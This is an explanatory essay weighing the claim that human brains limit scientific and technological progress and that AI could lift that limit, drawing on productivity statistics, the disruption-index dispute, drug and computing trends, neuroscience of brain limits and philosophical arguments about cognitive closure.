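# Does human intelligence limit technological progress, and could AI remove the limit?

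## What the claim says

The brain-limit claim is that the abilities of individual human brains are the main thing holding back science and technology. Proponents usually argue that discovery and invention have slowed since about the 1990s because people have already done most of what human minds can do, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could take the work further. Philosophers were debating the limits of the human mind long before anyone worried about a slowdown, and economists have debated, mostly separately, where growth comes from. AI systems that can do research have brought the two debates together.

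The claim has three parts:

1. Scientific and technological progress has slowed since about the 1990s.
2. The cause is the limited ability of human brains.
3. AI would remove that cause.

Any part of this claim can be true while the others are false. If progress hasn't slowed, human intelligence could still limit it, as much today as in 1960, and more capable machines would still speed it up. If progress has slowed, but only because firms stopped paying for risky research, then the first part is true and the second is false, and AI helps only if it makes research cheap enough for firms to fund it again. Even if the first two parts are true, the third can be false. An AI that learned from human writing might share human blind spots, or it might reason very well but still have to wait years for clinical trial results.

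### Where the claim comes from

The third part is the oldest. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Good had already described the idea in 1959, and Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

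B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice as much. His reply depends heavily on that guess, and he gives no support for it.

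The argument doesn't depend on technological progress having slowed, but it does assume that a shortage of intelligence is what limits machine design. If a better design also requires a new factory or a long run of experiments, each round of improvement has to wait for those, and machines may improve gradually rather than explosively.

John Horgan's book *The End of Science* (1996) makes a different case from the first two parts of the claim, although its title sounds similar. Its thesis, quoted in a review by Hayes (1996), refers to "physical, social and cognitive limits" on research. *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (Horgan, 1997), a summary of the book, gives the brain about one sentence, which says that natural selection shaped people for breeding, not for discovering deep truths of nature. Horgan argues that by far the greatest barrier is science's past success. Researchers have already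 found quantum mechanics, relativity and evolution by natural selection, and nobody can discover them again. That leaves mostly details, plus some deep questions that no experiment can reach. Horgan's favourite example is superstring theory, which holds that everything consists of tiny vibrating strings. The strings would be so small that probing them directly would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around, however clever the physicists were.

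The book is also weaker evidence about technology than about physics. In a 1997 lecture at McGill University, also called *The End of Science*, Horgan conceded that the book had not treated applied science as carefully as it should have, and that technology is harder to predict because it involves more invention. Thirty years on, in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, Horgan (2026) thinks applied science is losing momentum too. He admits that he did not foresee ChatGPT, but in February 2026 he doubted that AI would lead to genuine scientific breakthroughs. He had already considered the idea of machines taking over in the book's chapter on "machine science". In Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science*, he calls this kind of speculation fun but not to be taken too seriously. So Horgan, the best-known author on the end of science, accepts the first part of the claim, gives the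 second a minor role and rejects the third.

David Stephen, a writer on brain science, asserts all three in a short article from November 2025. In *AI Research Lab*, he observes that universities, laboratories and startups have multiplied while fewer major problems get solved, and infers that "human intelligence may have peaked". He says AI "holds promise" but acknowledges that it may not succeed.

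Stephen states the claim plainly but supports it with very little measurement. Stephen cites the $360 billion that four big technology companies spent on capital projects in a year and the fall in job openings since the launch of ChatGPT, but these figures measure investment and hiring. The argument needs a comparison of how many problems people solved in different periods, and Stephen never makes one. Stephen is also inconsistent about what went wrong, saying in one place that human intelligence has "peaked" and in another that it had "already dwindled" before AI arrived. A peak would mean that people today are as able as their grandparents but have reached a limit, while a decline would mean that they are less able, which old test scores might show. Stephen mentions the obvious alternative, that particular parties, devices or apps are to blame, but dismisses it.

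### How anyone could tell

Technological progress can't be measured directly, so economists mostly use total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital used does not explain. If a bakery doubles its bakers, ovens and flour and bakes twice as many loaves, its total factor productivity hasn't changed. But if it bakes a tenth more loaves with the same bakers, ovens and flour, it is using them better, and its total factor productivity has grown by a tenth.

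The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Productivity*, does this for the whole country by comparing the growth of output with the growth of a combination of inputs, including energy and materials as well as labour and capital. The BLS calls the gap between the two "the unexplained portion". It includes new technology, but also better skills and better ways of organising work, as the Asian Productivity Organization points out in its glossary entry *Total factor productivity*. The bakery's gain, for example, could come from a better yeast or just a better rota. The figure also leaves out a theorem that no business uses, so it can reflect some changes in technology while missing a good deal of science.

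The other common measure is research productivity, which is the rate of improvement in a technology or an economy divided by the number of researchers working on it. This measure can fall even when progress doesn't slow. If the number of researchers doubles and the rate of improvement stays the same, research productivity halves.

Research productivity can fall while progress stays steady, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. According to Scientific American, the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen found this pattern in science. Spending has grown vastly, while major breakthroughs, as ranked by scientists themselves, arrive at a near-constant rate. That would mean research has become less efficient, but it would not show that progress itself had slowed, which is what the first part of the claim says.

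### Walls, quagmires and bare brains

"Limited" can mean that there are truths humans can never find (a hard cap), or that humans can keep finding things, but more and more slowly (a soft cap). The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, compares a hard cap to a brick wall and a soft cap to a quagmire.

Philosophers have mostly written about an absolute limit, which Colin McGinn calls cognitive closure, the supposed inability of a kind of mind ever to grasp certain truths. Dogs will never understand prime numbers, and in McGinn's view humans will never understand how a brain produces consciousness, even though a natural explanation exists. Noam Chomsky speaks of "mysteries" in a similar sense, and Jerry Fodor expected there to be thoughts that people are not equipped to think. Boudry reports that Daniel Dennett replied in a public debate that a dog can't even understand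 the question about primes, let alone solve it. People can ask how consciousness arises, argue about it and sharpen the question as they go. This weakens the comparison with dogs, though it doesn't prove that people will ever find an answer.

Growth statistics are almost no help in judging whether there is a hard cap, because humans might never explain consciousness and still make better batteries every year. At most, the slowdown is evidence of a soft limit on the brain.

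A hypothetical example shows what a soft cap would mean for AI. Suppose the first discovery in a field takes one year, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The field makes six discoveries in the first century, and the seventh arrives in year 127. Discoveries never stop, but the waits between them keep growing. If a machine did all the work ten times as fast, the field would make nine discoveries in a century instead of six. The three extra discoveries would be well worth having, but they would fall far short of a tenfold increase, and the waits would still double. The claim that AI could remove the limit is therefore much stronger than the claim that it could speed up research.

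Reaching a truth could mean just having an accurate scientific account of something, or also grasping that account intuitively. *The end of science*, an academic paper by Boudry and colleagues, draws this distinction. Quantum mechanics is the usual example. Its predictions are extremely accurate and people build devices with it, yet Richard Feynman thought it safe to say that nobody understands it. For technology, the accurate account is enough. If an AI produced a correct theory of superconductors that no human could grasp intuitively, engineers would use it anyway.

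The brain-limit claim is about individual brains, but a person without tools can do much less than a society with instruments, mathematics and division of labour. No scientist can hold the whole climate system in mind, so scientists build computer models of it. Some people use "intelligence" to mean what goes on in one head, while others mean a civilisation's power to get things done, and this difference causes a fair amount of the disagreement over AI. If tools count as part of intelligence, AI is the latest in a long line of them, and the argument is over whether it is a different kind of tool from a telescope.

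This matters for the second part of the claim because human brains have hardly changed. Boudry says that people are biologically no different from their ancestors of 40,000 years ago. Something that stays the same can't by itself explain why progress was fast in one century and slower in the next. Anyone who blames the brain has to add something that did change, and the natural candidate is that problems got harder, until they were too much for a brain of fixed ability. That brings the brain-limit claim close to its main rival, which says only that problems got harder. The two differ on whether a much abler mind would help if it had the same laboratories, money and waiting times. The brain was the limit if such a mind would solve the remaining problems much faster than we do, and something else was if it would progress at about our pace.

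### Being needed and being the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits how fast a process can go, so adding more of anything else helps little. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) excerpts an essay in which Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force that needs planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't do much. Amodei wants people to ask, in the same way, what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

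Human intelligence is necessary for research, but that doesn't show it is the bottleneck. Research would stop without researchers, and most of it would also stop without electricity, yet nobody says that science is slow for lack of electricity. To show that something is the bottleneck, you have to look at what happens when there is somewhat more of it. In Amodei's air force, for example, the pilots are indispensable, but one more would be useless.

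The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes this exact with averages. Take two inputs of equal weight, which here can stand for thinking and everything else, and let both start at 1, so that their average is 1. Now let thinking grow without limit. If progress follows the ordinary average of the two, it grows without limit too. If it follows the harmonic mean, an average that leans heavily towards the smaller number, the formula is

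$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{\text{thinking}}+\frac{1}{\text{everything else}}}$$

and the result creeps up towards 2 and never passes it. With infinite intelligence, progress only doubles.

Jones suspects that real research behaves more like the harmonic mean, and gives economics as an example. Inverting the matrix for a single regression on a big dataset would take a lifetime by hand. A computer does it in a minute, but progress in understanding economies has not sped up nearly as much. This is a good example, but it doesn't rule out human intelligence as the limit. A machine that inverts matrices can't choose which question to ask or notice that the data are bad, and the rest of the thinking may well be what is still scarce in economics.

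Removing one bottleneck also exposes another. If the air force got all the planes it wanted, it would run out of fuel or runways. So even if human intelligence is the bottleneck today, AI would speed up progress only until something else became the limit, and how much progress that allows probably varies a lot by field. Jones expects enormous gains from a superintelligence in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics, and perhaps only modest gains where experiments are a large share of the work, as in drug development.

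There are four main explanations of what limits technological progress. The first is that the remaining problems are too hard for human minds to solve at a reasonable speed. The second is that people made the easy discoveries first, so each new one takes more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have supported this view with data on research productivity. The third is that markets give firms too little reason to develop good ideas or adopt existing ones. The fourth is that experiments, trials and construction take a certain amount of time, however intelligent the people involved are.

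## Has progress slowed since the 1990s?

No single measure captures progress, so the debate over a slowdown relies on several partial ones: output per hour worked, how later papers cite earlier ones, the cost of a new drug, computer speed, and scientists' ratings of past discoveries. Most of these show a slowdown at some point since 1945, but hardly any show one that began in the 1990s.

### Productivity

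Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In American businesses, it grew by about 2.8% a year from the late 1940s until 1973, then by only about 1.5% a year for the next two decades. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the earlier rate and in 47 years at the later one. Other rich countries slowed at about the same time, and an article in Asterisk dates the slowdown in advanced economies to fifty years ago.

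Around 1995 American productivity growth went back up to nearly 3% a year and stayed there for about ten years, while firms were buying computers and learning to use the internet. It then fell, averaging 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Western Europe largely missed the boom and has had weak productivity growth since the mid-1990s, so "since the 1990s" dates the slowdown much better for Europe than for the United States.

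World economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. These figures measure total output, so slower population growth accounts for some of the fall.

The answer also depends on how far back you look. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) puts the fastest progress sometime in the mid-20th century, yet includes a chart in which total factor productivity growth seems to have been falling since the 1920s. Asterisk stresses that American output per person has grown by a steady 2% a year for about a century and a half. If 2% is normal, the unusually fast growth after the Second World War needs explaining, rather than its end.

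US output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Single quarters are nearly useless as evidence because growth swings so much between them. The annualised rate was 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 2.1% in the second (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). The bureau first put the third-quarter rate at 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9%.

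Whether this counts as a revival depends on the starting year. The yearly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) average only about 1.6% for 2021 to 2025, barely above the rate during the slump of the 2010s. The gap between 1.6% and 2.3% comes mostly from 2020, when lockdowns closed restaurants and other businesses with low output per hour, which raised the average among those still open. Because counting from 2021 starts at that inflated level, late 2019 is the fairer starting point, and on that basis American labour productivity has recovered.

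Total factor productivity, the better proxy for technology, has recovered less clearly. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly series, it rose by 3.9% in 2021, fell by 1.1% in 2022, and grew by 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Output per hour rose by 2.2% in 2025, and the other 1.4 points came from workers having more equipment and software and from a more skilled workforce. Heavy investment can produce that kind of growth without any new inventions.

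Measurement error could explain the whole slowdown, as some critics claim, only if national accounts missed much more now than they did in 1960, and it isn't obvious that they do. The accounts are based on what people pay, so a free map on a phone hardly registers, though people once paid for worse ones. But statisticians have always missed gains like this. Antibiotics, for example, were worth far more to patients than their price.

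### The disruption index

Because productivity figures miss much of science, several groups have used citations to measure progress instead. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They found a steep fall in "disruptiveness" since the middle of the 20th century, and the result came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

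The disruption index is a citation measure of whether later work cites a paper or patent instead of its predecessors or together with them. The idea is that a real break with the past makes the older work unnecessary, so people stop citing it. For any paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. Researchers usually count the first five years after publication. The index is

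$$\frac{F-B}{F+B+R}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a paper has three references. Over the next five years, six papers cite it but none of its references, two cite both it and one of its references, and two cite one of its references but not the paper itself. Its score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If all eight of the papers that cite it had also cited one of its references, the score would be −0.8, marking it as a paper that builds on its predecessors without replacing them.

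If the database has lost the paper's reference list, no later paper can share a reference with it. All eight papers that cite it then count as citing it alone, and its score rises from a moderate value to 8/8, or exactly 1, the maximum. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this had happened on a huge scale. They found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the data. A bug in the plotting software had left these out of the 2023 study's histograms, but its averages still included them. They also checked the originals for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such gaps are more common in older records, so they make the early decades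 look more disruptive than they were. When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, together with a reply. By then the critics had softened their claim a little. They say in the published title that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, according to VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, says the correction doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

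In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, the longer version of their reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reran the analysis on SciSciNet, the critics' preferred database, excluding all papers without references. Average disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also criticized the database because a fifth of the entries they could match were editorials, obituaries, reviews and books, which wouldn't be expected to have references, rather than research. These included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several volumes of *Captain Underpants*. They argue that some papers without references do belong in the analysis, because work that opens a new field, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography, may have nothing to cite.

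The children's books are a fair objection to SciSciNet, but Holst and colleagues got much the same result from Web of Science, which the 2023 study used and which leaves out most such material. Funk told The Economist that Holst's team had reconstructed that data improperly. Outsiders can't easily check this because Web of Science is not open.

There is less disagreement about the size of the remaining decline. Using the critics' correction for missing references, Park and colleagues find that the index for papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They call this large because it is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, and because an increase of that size would lift a median paper to the 93rd percentile. But 0.082 is small on a scale from −1 to 1, and it moves a paper so far up the ranking only because nearly all papers score close to zero. Petersen, Arroyave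 and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, had made the same objection to the percentiles in an earlier study of team size.

Their main objection is that longer reference lists can lower a paper's score. In the example above, with the reference list restored, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If authors everywhere wrote longer reference lists, so that another 30 papers cited one of the three older works in passing, the score would drop to (6 − 2)/40, or 0.1, although the same people had received the paper in the same way. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Petersen and colleagues highlight a comparison between two famous papers. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96 and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, but the first has 6 references and the second has 452.

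One remedy is to leave R out of the formula. The example paper then scores 4/8, or 0.5, no matter how many other papers cite its predecessors. Park and colleagues tried this version and still found a decline. Petersen and colleagues reply that the shorter formula has its own bias, because self-citation and similar habits have increased B.

Much of this dispute has little bearing on whether progress has slowed since the 1990s. When Petersen and colleagues controlled for reference lists and team size in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, they found a trend no bigger than noise, with a slight rise in disruptiveness after 2005. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Park, Leahey and Funk, object in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* that these years come after the steepest part of the decline, which they place between 1945 and 1990. That is a reasonable defence of the 2023 study,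 but it also means that most of the decline happened before the 1990s.

Patents show a similar pattern. According to *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, above all in information technology. Part of the apparent fall in disruptiveness came from missing data. The database omits citations to patents from before it begins, so its earliest patents seem to have few predecessors and look more disruptive than they were.

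Wu and colleagues list 105 studies of the trend, and the large majority report a decline. Bad citation data is unlikely to explain all of it, because some of the studies don't use citations. One group analyzed the text of patents and found that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others measured car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. These results don't show that science is in trouble, though. The earliest car or phone in a dataset has no recorded predecessors, so some of these studies may have the same weakness as the early patent data. And if woodblock prints also became less disruptive, the index may be measuring how any tradition matures. AI research, a young field, fits that reading because it became more disruptive after 2014.

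The index is an average, so it can fall because ordinary work has multiplied. One of the listed studies, covering 41 million papers, found that the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, science produces as many breaks with the past as it did sixty years ago, and progress has not slowed even though each paper does less on average. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index as a measure of innovation altogether.

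### Drugs and computers

Progress is easier to measure in particular technologies. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that research spending per new drug approved in the United States, adjusted for inflation, had doubled about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold increase. They called this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

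The nine-year doubling in research spending per new drug ended around 2010, though many people still quote it in the present tense, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. In 2020 Michael Ringel and colleagues, including Scannell, reported that the number of new drugs per research dollar had stopped falling and begun to rise modestly. American regulators approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year from 2017 to 2024.

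A count of approvals treats a cure and a slightly better pill alike, and many recent drugs are for rare diseases. As late as 2022, Works in Progress complained that fewer blockbuster drugs were appearing. Even so, this measure fell for sixty years and then improved in the period when progress had supposedly ended.

The long fall also has several possible explanations. Patient recruitment, administration and monitoring have made clinical trials more expensive. A new drug also has to beat the existing ones, which grow in number every year. Tomašev and colleagues mention both explanations, but they also note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. By that measure, progress in biology would appear to have sped up enormously since the 1990s.

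Progress in computer hardware did slow, but only after the 1990s. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose quickly through the 1990s and nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Designers put several processors on each chip instead. The speed of the fastest supercomputers roughly doubled every year from 1993, then began to fall behind that trend between 2010 and 2015. By the early 2020s the fastest machine was about a tenth as fast as that trend predicted, which put it three to four years behind.

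Those machines were still getting faster, but more slowly than before. The speed of the fastest supercomputer also depends on how much someone will pay for chips and electricity, and the usual ranking includes only machines whose owners submit a result. Transistor density has grown more steadily. Asterisk reports that it grew at a constant 35% a year for fifty years, although the industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to sustain that rate. Clock speed has therefore stalled and supercomputer improvement has slowed, while transistor density has kept to its trend. Which of these best measures progress in computing depends on what the computer is for.

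### How scientists rate the prizes

Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen tried to avoid such proxies by asking scientists directly. For their 2018 Atlantic essay, *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, they showed physicists at leading universities pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which was more important. They did the same with chemists and biomedical scientists, then calculated how often the scientists rated a discovery from one decade above discoveries from the others.

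In physics, the winners came from the 1910s to the 1930s, the years of general relativity and quantum mechanics. Later decades did worse, apart from a partial revival in the 1960s. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century did slightly better than the first. Together, these results make up the near-constant rate of major breakthroughs mentioned earlier.

The comparison can't show what happened in the 1990s. It ends with the 1980s because, by 2018, the Nobel committees had rewarded few later discoveries. Collison and Nielsen took this gap as a bad sign. It may be one, but the committees often wait decades to reward a discovery, and since 2018 they have honoured some recent work. For example, the 2024 chemistry prize was awarded partly for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

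It has other weaknesses too. Physicists learn quantum mechanics as students and use it all their lives, so they may rate it above their colleagues' recent work. Computer science, the field that changed most in the period, has no Nobel Prize. But another bias favors recent discoveries. The number of prizes a year is fixed, while the number of scientists has grown many times over, so the winning discoveries are now the best of a much larger total. They should be better than before, unless important discoveries are becoming rarer per scientist. Even a flat ranking would therefore suggest that they are becoming rarer.

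### Different dates and no cause

Someone who wants progress to have slowed in a particular decade can usually find a measure that agrees.

| Measure | When it fell or slowed | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | After 1973, and again from the mid-2000s | Growth of 2.3% a year since late 2019 |
| Disruption index for papers | Mostly between 1945 and 1990 | Flat or slightly rising from 1995 to 2015, according to Petersen and colleagues |
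| New drugs per research dollar | 1950 to 2010 | Modest recovery |
| Processor clock speed | Mid-2000s | Little change |
| Fastest supercomputer | 2010 to 2015 | Growth below the old trend |
| Physicists' ranking of Nobel discoveries | After the 1930s | Too few prizes to compare |

The claim that progress has slowed since the 1990s is therefore too simple. There is strong evidence that productivity growth in rich countries has been slower since the 1970s than in the decades after World War II, but only weak evidence that science as a whole has produced fewer important discoveries since the 1990s. The return on each researcher or dollar has clearly fallen in many fields over a long time.

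None of these measures identifies a cause. Works in Progress compares research to picking fruit. A shrinking harvest could mean that the low branches are bare or that the pickers have unknowingly swapped their stepladders for footstools, and the size of the harvest can't show which. It lists several things that may have made researchers less effective, including time lost to grant applications, the price of housing in innovative cities and the effect of lead pollution on people's brains. To tell such explanations apart, researchers need a second measurement, closer to the suspected cause. For example, firms' patents per research dollar have not fallen since 1977, which counts against the view that inventors have run out of ideas.

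The recoveries are some evidence against the brain-limit claim, though. If human brains had simply reached their limit, it is hard to explain why American productivity growth doubled in the mid-1990s, or why drug research turned around in 2010. A defender of the claim could answer that computers and cheap gene sequencing temporarily made the same brains more productive. That may well be right, but it would mean that the pace of progress depends on tools as well as brains.

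## The case that the human brain is the limit

Most of the evidence that the human brain limits technological progress comes from people who were not arguing for that claim. Neuroscientists have worked out why brains are hard to improve, philosophers have argued that any evolved mind should expect to have blind spots, and an economist has measured how narrowly inventors now specialise. Their work suggests that human brains can't get much better, but the amount people have to learn keeps growing. If machines can avoid both problems, AI could take research further than people can.

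### Why brains are hard to improve

Natural selection could not have made people much cleverer by giving them more neurons, or neurons that signal faster, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, which draws on the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian.

A cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice. One problem with larger brains is signal delay. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons spaced further apart, so the axons, the thin fibres that carry signals between neurons, are longer and signals take longer to arrive. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but raises its speed by only about 40%. If speed rises with the square root of width, as that figure suggests, doubling the speed takes four times the width and four times the energy. Thicker axons also take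 up more space, which pushes the neurons further apart and lengthens the delays again.

Primates partly avoid this problem because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms. A rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms.

Making neurons and axons smaller still would make their signals noisier. A neuron produces electrical pulses by opening ion channels, tiny protein gates in its membrane, but heat can also make these gates open and shut at random. A thick axon has so many channels that these random movements average out. In a very thin one, a single channel opening by accident can set off a false pulse. In computer simulations by Faisal and Laughlin (2007, *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*), an axon 0.2 micrometres wide produced about one false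 pulse a second, and its signals lost about a quarter of their information over two millimetres. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false pulses became frequent enough to disrupt communication.

Laughlin told Scientific American that axons in the cortex are "pretty close to the physical limit". He put that limit at 150 to 200 nanometres, up to twice the width in the simulations. The axons that link neighbouring cells in the cortex average about 300 nanometres. The thinnest axons can therefore hardly shrink, but the average one could shrink somewhat, which would slow its signals.

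Energy also limits the brain, which makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports that neurons fire about four times a second on average, although they would transmit the most information at about 250 times a second. A signal that reaches a synapse, the junction with the next neuron, crosses it only about 20% of the time. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey's explanation is that our ancestors were often short of food, so natural selection favoured brains that transmit the most information per unit of energy rather than the most information overall. Laughlin argues more generally in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation* (2013) that energy supply and heat loss limit the processing power of any ordinary computer, and that neurons can handle very little energy for their size.

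The argument from noise is stronger than the argument from energy. Noise in ion channels follows from physics, so eating more would not remove it. The brain's tight energy budget is at least partly a result of evolving when food was scarce, and people with plenty of food could support neurons that use more energy. Hard thinking raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%.

Laughlin himself doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the article, he expects diminishing returns instead. That would be a soft cap on the evolution of better brains. It is a reason not to wait for biology to produce a cleverer species, but the brains people already have might still be good enough for the science that remains.

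### Ten bits per second

People can think about only a few things at once. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for seven items, plus or minus two. Many psychologists now put the number nearer four. A familiar pattern can count as one item, as when a chess master remembers a common formation of pieces. But nobody can hold an unfamiliar problem in mind if it has a dozen parts that all affect each other.

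People are also slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits are enough to pick one possibility out of 1,024. Markus Meister gave The Transmitter the example of a typist, who could type any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

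Zheng and Meister get this figure from an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. A keyboard with 32 keys could carry up to five bits per keystroke, or 50 bits per second, but English text carries only about one bit per character because it is so predictable. A "u" nearly always follows a "q", for example, and the end of a long word is easy to guess. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists do rely on this predictability, since they slow down drastically when copying random letters.

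Finger speed doesn't seem to be the limit. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so learning which one you have takes 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second. The champion at memorising binary digits memorised 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

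Ten bits per second is a very rough figure. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 for memorising digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, and *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) reports only 3 to 4 in a laboratory test of mental control. The estimate for listening to English is 13, while the estimate for speech in 17 languages is 39, though people can follow speech about as fast as others produce it. The two calculations probably differ in how much of the predictability of language they remove.

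The estimate also ignores how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text, and it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that counting those signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a published comment in which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that this kind of control occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. But Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for research.

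*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) adds that a few words can convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's knowledge. "It's the same bug as last time" contains very few bits, but it can save a colleague a week of work. Jiang also points out that nobody knows whether the brain processes plans or ideas faster than people express them.

A bigger problem with applying the figure of 10 bits per second to science is that bits measure how many possibilities an answer rules out, which has little to do with how hard the answer was to find. Whether a drug works is a single bit, but finding out can take ten years and a billion dollars, so nobody can work out from the figure how fast people should make discoveries.

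Zheng and Meister calculate that one neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. The human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. They therefore don't attribute the slowness to weak neurons, which fits badly with the argument from physics. People seem to be slow because they follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suspect that this limit dates back to the first brains, which only had to steer one body through one place, but they know of no mechanism that would explain it.

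If they are right, a bigger brain of the same design wouldn't help much, but a machine with a different design might, even if its parts were no better than neurons.

### Truths that may be out of reach

Cognitive closure would be a stricter limit than slowness, because it would put some truths out of the brain's reach at any speed. Colin McGinn argued for it in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) by comparing humans with other animals. A monkey can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are part of the natural world, so the limit is in the monkey's mind. Human minds also evolved, with their own ways of forming concepts, so it would be odd if they were the only ones with no gaps.

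McGinn also makes a more specific argument about consciousness. People know their own consciousness by introspection, which shows them nothing of the brain. They know the brain through their senses, which show them only objects in space, and a theory meant to explain those observations will introduce more things of the same kind. McGinn therefore thinks people cannot discover what connects consciousness to the brain. Critics reply that people, unlike monkeys, can extend their concepts with language and tools.

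Martin Rees, the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, applies the animal argument to science as a whole. His Edge essay, *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, is named after the belief he wants people to give up. Human brains evolved to cope with life on the savannah, so Rees finds it remarkable that they can make sense of atoms and galaxies. He suggests that some parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, just as Euclidean geometry is beyond apes, and may require a "post-human intellect".

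Rees also argues that even if computers can calculate anything calculable, some things may still be beyond the people who own them, because calculating something is different from grasping it. Anyone who has learned some geometry can picture a circle from its equation. The rule for drawing the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate fractal, is nearly as short, but nobody could picture the result from reading it.

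The general argument is persuasive, and humans probably do have blind spots. But the argument is much less useful for identifying one, because a question people can never answer looks just like one that is merely hard. For example, mathematicians tried for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem before one of them succeeded.

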